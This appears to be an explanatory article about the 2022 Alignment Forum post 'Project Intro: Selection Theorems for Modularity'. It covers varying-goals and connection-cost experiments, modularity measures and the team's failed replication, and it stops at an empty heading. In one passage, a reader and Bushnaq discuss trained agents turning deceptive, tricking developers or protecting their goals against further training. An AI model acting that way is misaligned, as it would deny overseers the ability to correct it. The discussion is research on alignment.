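# The 2022 Post "Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity"

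## From simulated evolution to selection theorems, 2005 to 2021

"Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity" is a research post about why some evolved or trained systems develop separable parts and others do not. It was published on 4 April 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). The listed authors are CallumMcDougall, Avery (surname Griffin) and Lucius Bushnaq. Eigil Rischel, a category theorist sometimes linked to the project, is not listed.

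The three worked together at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to start doing alignment research. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (adamShimi, 2021) announced a virtual camp from January to May, with about an hour of work on a normal weekday and seven on a weekend sprint day. Participants would work on open problems that mentors proposed and supervised. The team's mentor was John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose forum name is johnswentworth. After the camp, the team continued with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), according to *Selection Theorems: Modularity* (CallumMcDougall, 2022), the page that collects their posts. Their starting question came from Wentworth, who had taken it from biology.

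Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact more within themselves than with each other. An engineer might want a small neural network to steer a robot vacuum cleaner. A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths (the network's parameters) determine its output for a given input. The loss function scores how badly a network does, for example by adding the amount of dirt it misses to a heavy penalty for each fall down the stairs. Training means changing the parameters to lower that score. In a genetic algorithm, which is one way of training, the engineer makes a few hundred random networks, scores them, discards the worst, copies the best with small random mutations, and repeats this for many generations.

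That procedure doesn't specify the winning network's internal structure. The network might have one group of neurons for finding dirt and another for detecting edges, with a few connections between them, in which case each group would be a module. Or it might produce the same behaviour with every neuron doing a bit of both jobs.

In practice, genetic algorithms almost always produce non-modular networks, while living things are mostly modular. Wentworth's post *Evolution of Modularity* (2019) lists some of the evidence from biology. Researchers can use an algorithm to divide a map of a cell's protein network into parts, then check statistically that connections are denser within the parts than between them. Protein subunits keep working when biologists fuse them to other proteins. Biologists can swap a bacterium's receptor circuits so that it follows a different chemical, and they can turn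 a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes. It is hard to see how anyone could make such changes in a non-modular system, where changing one gene would disturb everything at once.

The 2009 paper *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* gives two reasons why simulated evolution produces non-modular solutions: they far outnumber modular ones, and they usually perform better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modularity, because so many of the possible mutations add a link between modules that at least one of them nearly always raises fitness. If this is right, a longer run or a bigger population would not produce modularity, and natural evolution must include some pressure that the standard simulations leave out.

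### Kashtan and Alon's experiments

In 2005 the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that the missing pressure toward modularity was a goal that keeps changing. They tested the idea on a system of logic gates and a system of neurons.

The logic circuits consisted of NAND gates, which take two true-or-false inputs and output "false" only when both are true. Enough NAND gates connected together can compute any logical function. *Facilitated Variation*, a 2008 paper using the same kind of circuit, describes the procedure. A string of bits, the "genome", encodes which gate connects to which. The fitness of a circuit is the fraction of all possible input combinations for which it gives the right output. The algorithm starts from random genomes, mutates them and keeps the fittest.

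When the goal stayed the same throughout, Kashtan and Alon got highly non-modular circuits, and this happened even when the goal itself came apart neatly. One goal in the 2008 paper combines two XORs with an OR, where XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With inputs x, y, z and w, such a goal looks like this:

(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

An engineer would build one block for each XOR and a small circuit to combine their outputs. Evolution under a fixed goal did not favor this division, and the evolved circuits lacked it.

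Then they began to switch the goal every 20 generations. They changed only a piece or two of the goal at a time, because a population would learn nothing from switching to completely random goals. Switching between goals that share subtasks is called "modularly varying goals", or MVG. For example, if the OR above is replaced with an AND, both XORs are still needed. The two goals agree whenever both XORs are true or both are false, and they disagree on the other 8 of the 16 input combinations, so a circuit with a perfect score on the first goal drops to 50% at the switch. A modular circuit needs only a small repair. The textbook XOR takes four NAND gates, an OR takes three and an AND takes two, so the eight gates that compute the XORs can stay as they are while a handful at the end change. A tangled circuit can't be repaired this easily, because the gates that would need to change also help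 compute the XORs.

The circuits that evolved under varying goals were modular, and their structure mirrored the structure of the goals. Kashtan and Alon measured modularity with the Q score, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. They also found that the circuits reached a given level of performance much faster than under a fixed goal, even though they had to change their behaviour every 20 generations.

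Their second experiment, the retina task, uses the same design with neurons instead of gates. A network of fewer than twenty neurons receives a grid of eight pixels, four wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left half count as a left object, and certain patterns on the right half count as a right object. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024), describing a later experiment with the task, explains that it divides naturally because a network can decide whether there is an object on each side separately and then combine the answers. With the fixed goal "left and right", Kashtan and Alon got non-modular networks. When they alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", they reported networks with one module for each side of the grid and a small final part that handled the "and" or the "or". Only the final part had to change when the goal switched.

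These results are striking for such a simple change to the procedure, but the systems were very small, and the experimenters had designed the goals to split into two halves. No simulation of this sort can show whether natural environments vary that neatly. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) proposed an alternative to MVG in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, arguing that a direct pressure to use fewer connections produces modularity.

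### Wentworth's summary for alignment readers

Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* is based on a chapter of Alon's systems biology textbook and mostly retells the 2005 work. He added a general interpretation: "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment." On this view, a subgoal that varies a lot should end up with its own part, and requirements that never change should produce a system without clearly separate parts.

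He conceded that he had seen no quantitative evidence that natural evolution works this way, and offered examples from Alon's book instead. Bacteria differ in which chemicals they need to pursue or avoid and in how they trade off speed against energy, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and motion. An animal that moves to a new habitat may find different food but the same air, and animals have a digestive tract separate from their lungs. By contrast, the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, has a job that hardly varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

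The ribosome is the most useful of these, since a neatly modular ribosome would have counted against the theory, but it is only one molecule. Modular organs are what the theory was meant to explain, so they can do little to confirm it. Nobody in this discussion had measured how much the demands on a lung or a ribosome vary.

### What a selection theorem is

Two years later, in *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) named this kind of claim and made it part of a research programme. Wentworth defines a selection theorem as a result about what "type signature" of agent a selection process will favour across some broad class of environments. The process can be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning system, or a market in which unprofitable firms disappear. "Type signature" is a programmer's term for the kind of data a function takes in and returns. For an agent, it covers questions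 such as what sort of object a goal is, what a world model consists of, and how the two fit together.

His main example is coherence arguments. A trader might prefer apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and be willing to pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. Someone with all three fruits could repeat this cycle of swaps indefinitely and collect three pennies each time. Coherence theorems generalise from cases like this to show that any strategy that is not "dominated" is equivalent to maximising expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number and choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some.

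So far, this is only mathematics about strategies. The claim about selection adds that if evolution or a market weeds out agents that lose resources for nothing, the remaining agents should behave like expected-utility maximisers. Wentworth also wanted the claim to be substantive, and in the comments under a follow-up post he asked in what sense an *E. coli* bacterium approximates such a maximiser when a rock does not.

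He acknowledged that the existing theorems fall short. Many assume an agent without internal state (memory or any other changing condition that affects its choices), but humans and many trained AI systems have it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the proposal for a newsletter, added that coherence arguments prove little without an extra assumption, such as the existence of a money-like resource that the agent does not value for its own sake. Shah still thought it plausible that the programme would give a better picture of how AI systems will behave.

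Wentworth thought such theorems would help AI safety researchers, who did not yet know what kind of thing to look for. If training can produce an agent with its own goals inside a network, researchers need to be able to find those goals in the network, which is difficult without some idea of the form that goals take. The name has since spread beyond the forum. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves quantitative "selection theorems" showing that an agent that performs close to the best possible, on average, over structured families of prediction tasks must have a structured internal state that predicts what its actions will lead to.

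### Why Wentworth expected a theorem about modularity

Three days after the first post, Wentworth (2021) published a follow-up, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, in which he named internal structure as the problem he found most interesting. He asked whether evolved agents have separate modules for their world model, their goals and their search for good actions, and he thought that large agents evolved in sufficiently complex environments would. A theorem about modularity in general seemed to him the place to start, since it could lead to theorems about the modules of an agent in particular.

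Wentworth expected the important results to concern optima that are robust and broad. A robust optimum is a design that keeps working when the environment shifts a little. Kashtan and Alon's simulations are an example, because the circuits that coped with a shifting goal were the modular ones. But as far as he knew, nobody had turned that finding into a general theorem. The argument also depends on the environment itself being modular, because otherwise the system would have no modular structure to match.

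He relied on the natural abstraction hypothesis for that premise. According to the hypothesis, the world has low-dimensional summaries that capture nearly all the information about one part of the world that matters to distant parts. For example, the temperature of a room can stand in for the motion of every molecule. The hypothesis also holds that humans use these summaries and that many other kinds of mind will find and use them too.

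A broad optimum is one where small changes to the parameters do little harm. Evolution and the methods that train neural networks have trouble reaching any other kind, because gradual improvement can't lead to a superb design surrounded by terrible ones. Wentworth gave what he called "hand-wavy" arguments that modular designs are broad. If a module has a hundred parameters but passes only two numbers to the rest of the system, then on any given input there are many ways to change its parameters without changing those two numbers, so the rest of the system is unaffected.

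Charlie Steiner, a commenter, thought that body plans seem to use modules to let a small mutation make a big change that isn't automatically bad, such as an extra body segment, rather than to hide changes. Steiner gave the example of the HOX genes, which control the layout of the body. In Steiner's rough notation, G is the genome, E is the environment and F is fitness. Wentworth's argument about breadth concerns a low d²F/dG², meaning that fitness falls gently as the genome mutates. Steiner suspected that evolution had instead favoured a low dG/dE, meaning that a small change in the genome is enough to meet a change in the environment, but admitted to knowing little about the Precambrian, when much of this happened.

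Wentworth did not reply in the thread. The objection seriously weakens the argument from breadth, at least for body plans, but not the argument from varying goals. If modular circuits did well in 2005 because only a few gates had to change each time the goal switched, then a low dG/dE fairly describes their advantage.

Another reader found a plainer fault. Wentworth had backed up the argument from breadth with some calculus. Near an optimum, the matrix of second derivatives describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and for two parameters its determinant is

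f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂²

where f₁₁ and f₂₂ are the curvatures along each parameter and f₁₂ measures how strongly the two interact. The determinant is largest when the interaction is zero. Wentworth took a large determinant to mean a broad optimum, and concluded that weak interaction between modules makes for breadth.

But a large determinant means a narrow optimum. Suppose both curvatures are 2, and consider the region in which the loss rises by no more than a small amount ε. With no interaction, the determinant is 4 and the region's area is about 3.14ε. With an interaction of 1, the determinant falls to 3 and the area grows to about 3.63ε. So with the curvatures held fixed, interaction makes the optimum broader, the reverse of what Wentworth wanted. He answered that it was "embarrassingly plausible" that he had made a sign error and that the whole argument was exactly wrong. The participants then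 discussed a possible repair, which did not convince everyone, and one of them mentioned hoping to join AI Safety Camp the next month to work on Wentworth's topics.

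## What the April 2022 post proposed

The team had worked part-time for about ten weeks when it published "Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity", and none of its members had done alignment research before. They had started with Kashtan and Alon's idea of varying goals, then widened the project to every kind of pressure that might produce modules. They ultimately wanted a small number of selection theorems that specify when modularity arises in any evolved or trained system.

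### Why modules might matter for alignment

One of their reasons was interpretability, the study of what trained networks do internally. People tend to explain a task by dividing it into parts. Someone describing how to tell a cat from a dog might mention the shape of the face, then the whiskers. If a network had a module for each of these, researchers could study them one at a time. The authors left open whether real modules match human concepts, since a network could divide neatly into parts that make no sense to people.

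Wentworth also saw a use for selection theorems in interpretability. Researchers who have worked out how one network functions have to redo much of that work when a new design appears. With the right theorem, they could identify which feature of the training environment favoured a structure they had found. They would then know what to look for in other networks trained in similar environments.

The authors' other reason concerned goals. People seem to keep their goals somewhat separate from their knowledge of the world. For example, someone who wants coffee can learn that the café has moved without wanting coffee any less. If an AI agent's goal also had its own module, researchers might be able to find it and change it. If trained agents don't normally develop goal modules, researchers could look for training conditions that favour them.

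The authors had a rough idea for such conditions. An agent would have to navigate a small two-dimensional world to achieve an objective. Training would keep changing the objective but always require the same navigation skills, perhaps with a connection cost as extra pressure. They hoped the agent would develop a separate module for the objective. They also considered the reverse, with a fixed objective and changing skills. They thought either experiment was many months away, if it was possible at all.

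They then described a scenario in which goal modules might help to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The developers begin with a system too weak to harm anyone or trick them, and use trial and error to give it good goals. They then find the parameters that contain those goals, freeze them so that further training can't alter them, and train the rest of the system until it is superintelligent. The developers would also have to make sure that training always favoured keeping the old module in use, because the growing system could otherwise develop new goals elsewhere and stop using the frozen ones.

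The authors wrote that they "highly doubt" this would work, and they offered the story only to show why they cared about such basic research. Their doubt seems right, and one reason follows from their remark that human goals point to things in a person's world model. Suppose a frozen goal module favours actions that increase its fortieth input, which tracks human welfare. If further training changes the world model so that this input tracks something else, the agent has a new goal even though the frozen parameters haven't changed.

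A reader questioned whether freezing would make any difference. The reader took *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that acquire goals of their own, to imply that an agent settles into being robustly aligned, corrigible (willing to let people correct it), or deceptive before it reaches superintelligence. So if the first phase of training produced an agent with human values, those values should survive the second phase even without freezing.

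Bushnaq replied that an agent could probably protect its goals during training if it understood the training environment, the training method and its own parameters. But the story requires an agent too weak to trick its developers, and such an agent is probably also too weak to tell them how to preserve its values. There might be a level of intelligence at which it could tell them this but not trick them, though Bushnaq would not base a security strategy on that. This is a good reason to want some outside protection for a weak agent's goals, but it doesn't show that freezing parameters would provide it.

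### Measuring modularity in a network

To test any of this, the team needed to measure modularity. They used Kashtan and Alon's measure, the Q score, which comes from the general study of networks, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Newman points out in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that counting the edges between groups is not enough. Putting all the nodes in one group reduces that count to zero, so Q makes a comparison with what would be expected by chance.

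*Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* gives the formula as a sum over the groups:

Q = Σ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all edges inside group i, and aᵢ is the fraction of all edge ends at nodes in group i. If edges formed without regard to the groups, both ends of an edge would fall in group i with probability aᵢ², so the formula subtracts aᵢ².

For example, two triangles joined by a single edge make a network of six nodes and seven edges. Each triangle contains three of the seven edges and seven of the fourteen edge ends. If the groups are the two triangles, then

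Q = 2 × (3/7 − (1/2)²) ≈ 0.36

Other divisions score lower. Putting all the nodes in one group scores 0. Splitting them into three pairs, with the two nodes on the joining edge as one pair and the remaining two nodes of each triangle as the others, scores about 0.08. To score a network, a program searches for the division with the highest Q.

A raw Q score is hard to interpret. According to *Quality functions in community detection* (2007), values of about 0.3 to 0.4 usually indicate clear modules, but the highest possible Q tends to rise with the size of the network, and random networks can also score high. *Comparing community structure identification* describes a random network with 128 nodes and 1,024 edges whose best division has a Q of 0.208, even though the network has no real structure.

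The team therefore used a normalised version of the score. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, write it as

Qₘ = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

where Q_real is the network's own score and Q_rand is the average score of random networks with the same number of edges at each node. They estimate the upper limit, Q_max, as 1 − 1/M for a network with M modules. For the two triangles this limit is 0.5. Averaging the best score over every possible wiring of six nodes with the same numbers of edges gives a Q_rand of about 0.185, so

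Qₘ ≈ (0.357 − 0.185) / (0.5 − 0.185) ≈ 0.55

A random network of this size and density already has about half the triangles' raw score. Correcting for this is especially important for small networks like those in the retina task.

Parter and colleagues used the normalised score to look for the effect of varying goals in real organisms. They compared the metabolic networks of 117 bacterial species, in which nodes are chemicals and edges are reactions. Species from more variable habitats had more modular networks, with a correlation of 0.63. But those species also tended to have larger networks, and the correlation fell to 0.24 once the researchers removed the effect of size. This still gives the theory some support from outside a simulation, but much less than a correlation of 0.63 would.

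The AI Safety Camp team used Q for lack of anything better, and had several complaints about it. To calculate Q, researchers first have to turn the neural network into a graph, which means deciding what counts as the strength of an edge. Some use the sizes of the parameters and others use the correlation between two neurons' activity, and the team saw no deep reason to prefer one choice over another. One commenter reported using a different graph measure instead of Q in their own papers.

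A more basic complaint was that connections are not the same as communication. Suppose a neuron in one module sends a signal to two neurons in another module, and both pass it to a third neuron, one with a weight of +1 and the other with a weight of −1. The third neuron always receives a total of zero. The graph has two edges between the modules, which lower its Q score, yet the signal has no effect beyond the two neurons that receive it.

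The authors suspected that a better measure would be based on information. The obvious candidate, mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, but it fails when two parts of a network receive the same input. For example, one part might identify the animal in a photograph while another, with no connection to the first, classifies the weather. If each part's activity contains enough detail to reconstruct the photograph, the activity of one part can largely be predicted from the activity of the other. Their mutual information is then very high, although they never communicate.

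Measuring only the information that remains once the input is known doesn't solve the problem, because in an ordinary network the input determines the activity of every neuron. No uncertainty remains, so the measure is zero for every pair of parts, whether or not they communicate. The team proposed a different measure later that year.

### Defining a modular change of goal

The theory also needed a definition of modular change in the environment. The papers the team had read did not give one, and seemed to rely on recognising such changes by eye. The team started from the idea that a goal is probably modular if people naturally think of it in parts. But people can miss a division that exists, so the team asked instead whether any possible network could handle the goal in parts.

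Suppose training switches between two loss functions, L₁ and L₂. The post calls the switch modular if there are possible networks N₁ and N₂ that do well on L₁ and L₂ respectively and have identical parameters except in one module. "Doing well" provisionally means reaching the lowest possible loss, and the post considers only networks with far more parameters than the task needs.

The retina task fits this definition, since networks for its two goals can share their detectors and differ only in the final part. The authors expected such changes to occur in nature because of the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, a summary such as temperature can change while the terrain stays the same.

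Taken literally, the definition is too broad. If N₁ and N₂ differ in several modules, the authors allow those modules to count together as one. Every change would therefore count as modular, because all the modules together make up the whole network. The authors planned to replace the yes-or-no definition with a sliding scale, which might have solved this problem.

A reader found a more serious problem. Often a network needs only a tenth of its parameters to do its job. In a network with 1,000 parameters, for example, 100 might be enough to play noughts and crosses, and 100 might also be enough to recognise handwritten digits. N₁ uses its first 100 parameters for the game, N₂ uses its first 100 for the digits, and both have the same 900 idle parameters. The two networks differ only in one small module, so the switch counts as modular, although the tasks have nothing in common. The authors'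 assumption about network size makes this worse, since a network with far more parameters than it needs will nearly always have enough idle ones for this to happen.

The reader suggested two repairs and saw problems with both. The first was to call a switch between tasks more modular when fewer parameters have to change. The reader thought this would mostly measure the difficulty of the easier task, because two easy tasks need few parameters even if they share nothing. Also, a network large enough to contain complete circuits for both tasks can switch between them by changing only the few parameters that connect each circuit to the output, so the first repair would give such a switch a high score for any pair of tasks.

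The second repair was to discard the irrelevant parameters and then apply the original definition. This handles both tricks. Without their irrelevant parameters, the game network and the digit network have nothing in common, while the two retina networks still share their detectors. But the repair depends on a good definition of "irrelevant", and the reader expected people to find loopholes in any such definition. A single loophole is enough, because the original definition requires only that a suitable pair of networks exist among all possible networks. For example, if "irrelevant" meant "has no effect on the output", N₁ and N₂ could still pass the test if their 900 spare parameters changed the output in a way that didn't affect the loss.

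Bushnaq called the objection "a very good point", agreed the first repair was bad, and considered the second more promising but in need of more thought. McDougall hoped progress on an information-based measure would help, since the information a module shares with the output might show how relevant the module is. The team did not yet have such a measure, so it could not yet settle the definition.

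### The argument from dimensions

To explain why modular changes would lead to modular networks, the authors relied on the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the difficulty of a search as the number of things to adjust goes up. With ten possible values per parameter, trying every combination takes 100 attempts for two parameters and 10²⁰ for twenty.

When the goal switches from L₁ to L₂, a typical non-modular network may have to change nearly all its parameters, whereas the modular network N₁ has to change only one module. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions, so N₁ should adapt faster.

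How much faster depends on the training method. The usual method for modern networks is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Near a good solution, training time depends roughly on the ratio of the loss's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. The authors found it hard to work out how this ratio grows with the number of parameters, D. They guessed that it grows somewhere between √D and D, and asked readers for advice.

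On that guess, cutting the search from 1,000 parameters to 100 speeds it up by a factor of between

√1,000 / √100 ≈ 3.2 and 1,000 / 100 = 10

The authors thought that far from a good solution, where gradient descent can get stuck, the time probably grows much faster with D, which would make the advantage larger. Genetic algorithms might behave differently. Kashtan and Alon used one, so the estimate of 3 to 10 times doesn't apply directly to the experiments the argument was meant to explain.

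The argument also assumes that training can change only the module that needs changing. A reader named Simon had suggested that modular systems might arise because several small networks are easier to train than one large one. Bushnaq answered that training a modular system is not like training separate networks, because the optimiser (the training method) uses only the score of the whole system. If the third module is excellent and the fifth is terrible, the total score is bad, and the optimiser will keep changing the third module and make it worse.

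The same objection applies to the team's own argument. After a switch, the score does not directly indicate that nine-tenths of the network is already correct. If random mutations fall evenly on 1,000 parameters, only one in ten hits one of the 100 that need to change, and many of the others damage parts that work. A speed-up based on searching a tenth of the dimensions is therefore closer to a best case.

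McDougall suggested that evolution may partly avoid this difficulty by rewarding subtasks. For example, the earliest eyes were useful just for detecting bright areas, long before they could form an image. Bushnaq thought Simon's idea might work in another form. In this version, the more parameters a network has, the more interactions the optimiser has to fine-tune, until it can only find a good solution by setting many interactions to zero. This would explain why tiny evolved networks are tangled while organisms and large modern networks show some modularity. It would be easy to test by training networks of different sizes, which the team put on its to-do list.

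The argument would have a gap even if training could find the right module at once, because it compares a modular network with a typical tangled one, while selection favours whichever network adapts fastest. If N₁ must change 100 parameters at every switch, a tangled network that happens to need only five changes could adapt faster than the modular one. Tangled solutions greatly outnumber modular ones, so it would not be surprising if a few had this property. The authors raised the problem themselves, adding that they wished they had "seriously considered that earlier".

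## The failed replication and the revised hypothesis

Early in the project, the researchers tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's work, but "Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity" reports that "the replication has mostly failed". They came to this problem only after that.

The team chose the retina task over the logic circuits because its neural networks were simpler to implement. As in the original, they evolved some networks under a fixed goal and others under an alternating one. Their main change was to use a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon's for choosing parents, the networks that leave copies in the next generation. They tried several variations of this rule, along with different mutation rates and population sizes. The networks were non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals.

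The team thought the parent rule shouldn't matter, because an effect that is supposed to explain modularity throughout biology ought to survive small changes to a simulation. That is a fair point about the theory's scope, but the rule is part of how varying goals are supposed to work. They are supposed to give more offspring to the networks that recover fastest after a switch, and the parent rule determines how many more. For example, if a rule copies every network in the better half equally often, a network that recovers very quickly has no more offspring than one that is slightly above average.

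The team was working on a more exact replication and planned to return to the logic circuits. Until then, its failure to reproduce the retina finding suggested at most that the finding was fragile.

### Modularity from a connection cost

For a while the team considered dropping varying goals and testing the next theory. It changed its mind because of the 2013 experiment in which Clune and colleagues used the same retina task but added a connection cost.

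They did two sets of 50 runs with the fixed goal "left and right". Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. In one set, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. The cost counted in only a quarter of selection decisions, so performance still mattered more.

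Then they tested how quickly the networks could adapt. They took networks with perfect scores, changed the goal once, and counted the generations until a perfect network appeared again. They also did this in the other direction, starting from "left or right". The table gives the results, which are medians in every row but the second.

| | Performance only | With connection cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
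| Q score after 25,000 generations | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

To find out why the cost had this effect, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favor modular ones. However, the perfect networks with the lowest cost were modular.

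Some of the difference in Q may come from the measure itself. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, Espinosa-Soto (2018) generated random ten-node networks and found that Q averaged 0.278 with 20 connections and 0.135 with 50. A cost that removes connections will therefore tend to raise the raw Q score even if the remaining connections are random. Consistent with this, Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost raised Q even on a task with no natural division, where the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on.

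The second row of the table is harder to explain away, because sparse networks have no obvious reason to separate the left inputs from the right ones in over half of the runs. A connection cost still produced modular networks when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs, and when they counted connections instead of measuring their length. The separation therefore does not seem to result from the length penalty grouping pixels on the same side because they are close together.

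The adaptation speeds are less clear evidence for modularity. The networks evolved with a connection cost also had fewer connections, so there was less to adjust. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also produces a hierarchy of modules, and that hierarchy improves adaptability even after controlling for modularity. Modularity probably explains some, but not all, of the drop from 65 generations to 3.

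### Are connection costs the general cause?

Wentworth had already discussed connection costs with Kaj Sotala in the comments on his 2019 post, and gave two reasons for doubting that they are the main cause of modularity in biology. If they were, he would expect organisms to devote a large share of their resources to connections. The human brain arguably does, but a bacterium's signalling molecules take few resources, mainly because it doesn't need many copies of them. His other reason was that the theory needs a delicate balance, with connection costs high enough to have an effect but not so high that they overwhelm the benefit of having connections.

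The first reason seems weaker to me than the second, one might say, but a cost need not be large to matter.

Selection can act on small costs if they persist long enough, and Clune and colleagues point to costs other than resources, such as slower signals and limited space for molecules to bind to a gene. They concede that the strongest evidence for such selection comes from blood vessels and nervous systems.

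Their experiment doesn't fully resolve the worry about balance. They got similar results when the cost counted in every selection decision instead of a quarter of them, which suggests the balance isn't very delicate. But their algorithm keeps networks with many different trade-offs between performance and cost, and never combines the two into one score. An organism has only one fitness, so a badly balanced cost could still do what Wentworth feared.

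Bushnaq later wrote that it was "basically confirmed" that connection costs play a significant part. A network with a limited number of connections has to keep the most necessary ones, and since some features of the world are more closely linked than others, the network will reflect that to some degree. He didn't think this was the whole explanation, because the link between modularity and adaptation seemed to him "too intuitive and well backed" to be unimportant. "Well backed" overstates the evidence, given his own team's failed replication.

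Espinosa-Soto's results also suggest a partial role for costs. In his simulations of gene networks, sparseness was neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity, but it amplified other pressures that produced it.

### Networks tuned to one switch

The adaptation test gave the team a possible explanation for its failed replication. Clune and colleagues had changed the goal only once, after the networks had finished evolving. A few tangled networks might have been very good at adapting to that particular change, but selection had not favoured them over other tangled networks. A typical tangled network therefore adapted more slowly than the modular ones.

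Kashtan and Alon, by contrast, had repeated the same switch, so the networks that recovered fastest from it left the most copies, whether or not they were modular. A long run may well find non-modular networks that are tuned to that switch. Similarly, a student who knows that an exam alternates between two question papers can memorise both sets of answers, and would have to learn the subject only if the questions were new.

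On this hypothesis, modular networks handle changes of a certain kind well, including unforeseen ones, but a tangled network can be better at any one change it has encountered many times. The post connects this with abstraction. An optimiser with perfect information about its task produces a finely tuned mess, and modules become useful when the future is uncertain.

The retina task is an awkward case for this hypothesis, because a modular network can handle the switch with almost no change. In Clune and colleagues' model, the final neuron adds up its inputs and a threshold value, and answers "true" if the total is at least zero. Suppose that each of two detectors sends it +1 for an object and −1 for no object:

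| Objects present | Total with threshold −1 | Total with threshold 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 (true) | 2 (true) |
| One | −1 (false) | 0 (true) |
| Neither | −3 (false) | −2 (false) |

The first threshold gives "and", and the second gives "or". A single mutation can switch the modular network from one to the other, so a tangled network can match it but can't need fewer mutations. The hypothesis could still be right if tangled networks that also need only one mutation are much easier to find, but that is a weaker claim than the one in the post.

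Clune and colleagues also had evidence against it. Besides their runs with a fixed goal, they ran the same task without a connection cost, alternating between the same two goals. At the best switching rate, these networks became about as modular as those evolved with a connection cost and a fixed goal. The effect weakened when the goal changed too slowly. The post doesn't discuss these runs, although they are the nearest thing to the independent replication its authors were asking readers for.

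Simulations of other systems give the hypothesis some support. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) alternated the target of simulated gene networks and found no increase in modularity for any combination of parameters. It also found no increase when only half of the genes took part in the alternation. So alternating targets don't always produce modules, but many details of the models could explain the difference between these results.

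The post also considers a simpler explanation, that the team's search could not find modular solutions. The team's plan to repeat the 2013 experiment would help to test this. If the networks became modular once the team added a connection cost, the search could evidently find such solutions. Clune and colleagues' alternating runs make some fault in the team's set-up more likely than the post suggests.

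To test the tuning hypothesis itself, "Project Intro: Selection Theorems for Modularity" proposed "randomly sampled modularly varying goals", or RMVG. Training would switch between many random goals that share the same subtasks, and no goal would repeat often enough for a network to become tuned to it. If the hypothesis is right, this should remove the advantage of tangled networks and produce modules without a connection cost. The post also raised the possibility that the optimiser might fail to settle on any good solution.

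The retina task is too small for a strict version of this test. Its two subtasks each give a yes-or-no answer, and there are only 16 ways to combine them into a final answer. Six of those ignore at least one side, which leaves ten goals. At 20 generations per goal, a run of 25,000 generations would have 1,250 periods, so each goal would come up about 125 times. Four subtasks would allow 65,536 goals, enough to avoid repeats.

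### Sensors and specialised genes

One reader doubted that switching goals in this way should produce modules. The reader imagined a microbe that lives in the soil for a week, so that some generations live in winter and others in summer. Evolution could redesign the microbe whenever the season changes, but it would make more sense for the genome to include a "season sensor" that triggers the right behaviour. The reader thought the team's experiment relied on the first approach, redesign after each change, and had no strong expectation that it would work.

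The retina networks could not have evolved a sensor, because their only inputs were the eight pixels, which did not indicate the current goal. Real microbes can evolve one. Vanderbilt University's *Researchers Discover the Evolution of Seasonal Anticipation in Cyanobacteria* describes a 2024 finding that bacteria that reproduce every five to six hours become more resistant to cold when the days are short. According to Quanta Magazine's *Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* (2024), the bacteria turn on seasonal genes, some of which adjust the composition of their cell membranes.

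Bushnaq agreed that varying goals did not directly cover the microbe, and referred the reader to work on gene specialisation. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated networks of ten genes that turn each other on and off until they settle into a stable pattern. They selected for one pattern for 500 generations, then spent 1,500 more selecting for networks that could produce both that pattern and a second one, depending on the starting conditions. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five differed.

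Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, the normalised score went from −0.1 to 0.7, with the five constant genes in one module and the five changing genes in another. When all ten genes differed between the patterns, modularity did not rise. The researchers concluded that connections between constant and changing genes cause interference, because they tend to make the constant genes change or keep the changing genes constant. Selection removes those connections, which leaves two modules.

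Bushnaq thought this was very much the same dynamic as varying goals, since the two patterns share most of their structure and differ in one part. The two cases are similar, but varying goals select for networks that can be redesigned quickly, while these networks never need redesigning because one genome handles both conditions. Espinosa-Soto notes that modularity persists after new gene patterns have evolved, whereas under varying goals it falls once the switching stops. This makes specialisation a better explanation for body parts that have faced nearly the same demands for millions of years.

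In its literature review, the team treated specialisation as a broader theory that includes varying goals as a special case, and planned no separate test of it. The team also wrote that there seemed to be no follow-up studies, but Espinosa-Soto's 2018 paper is one.

### Can one part do everything?

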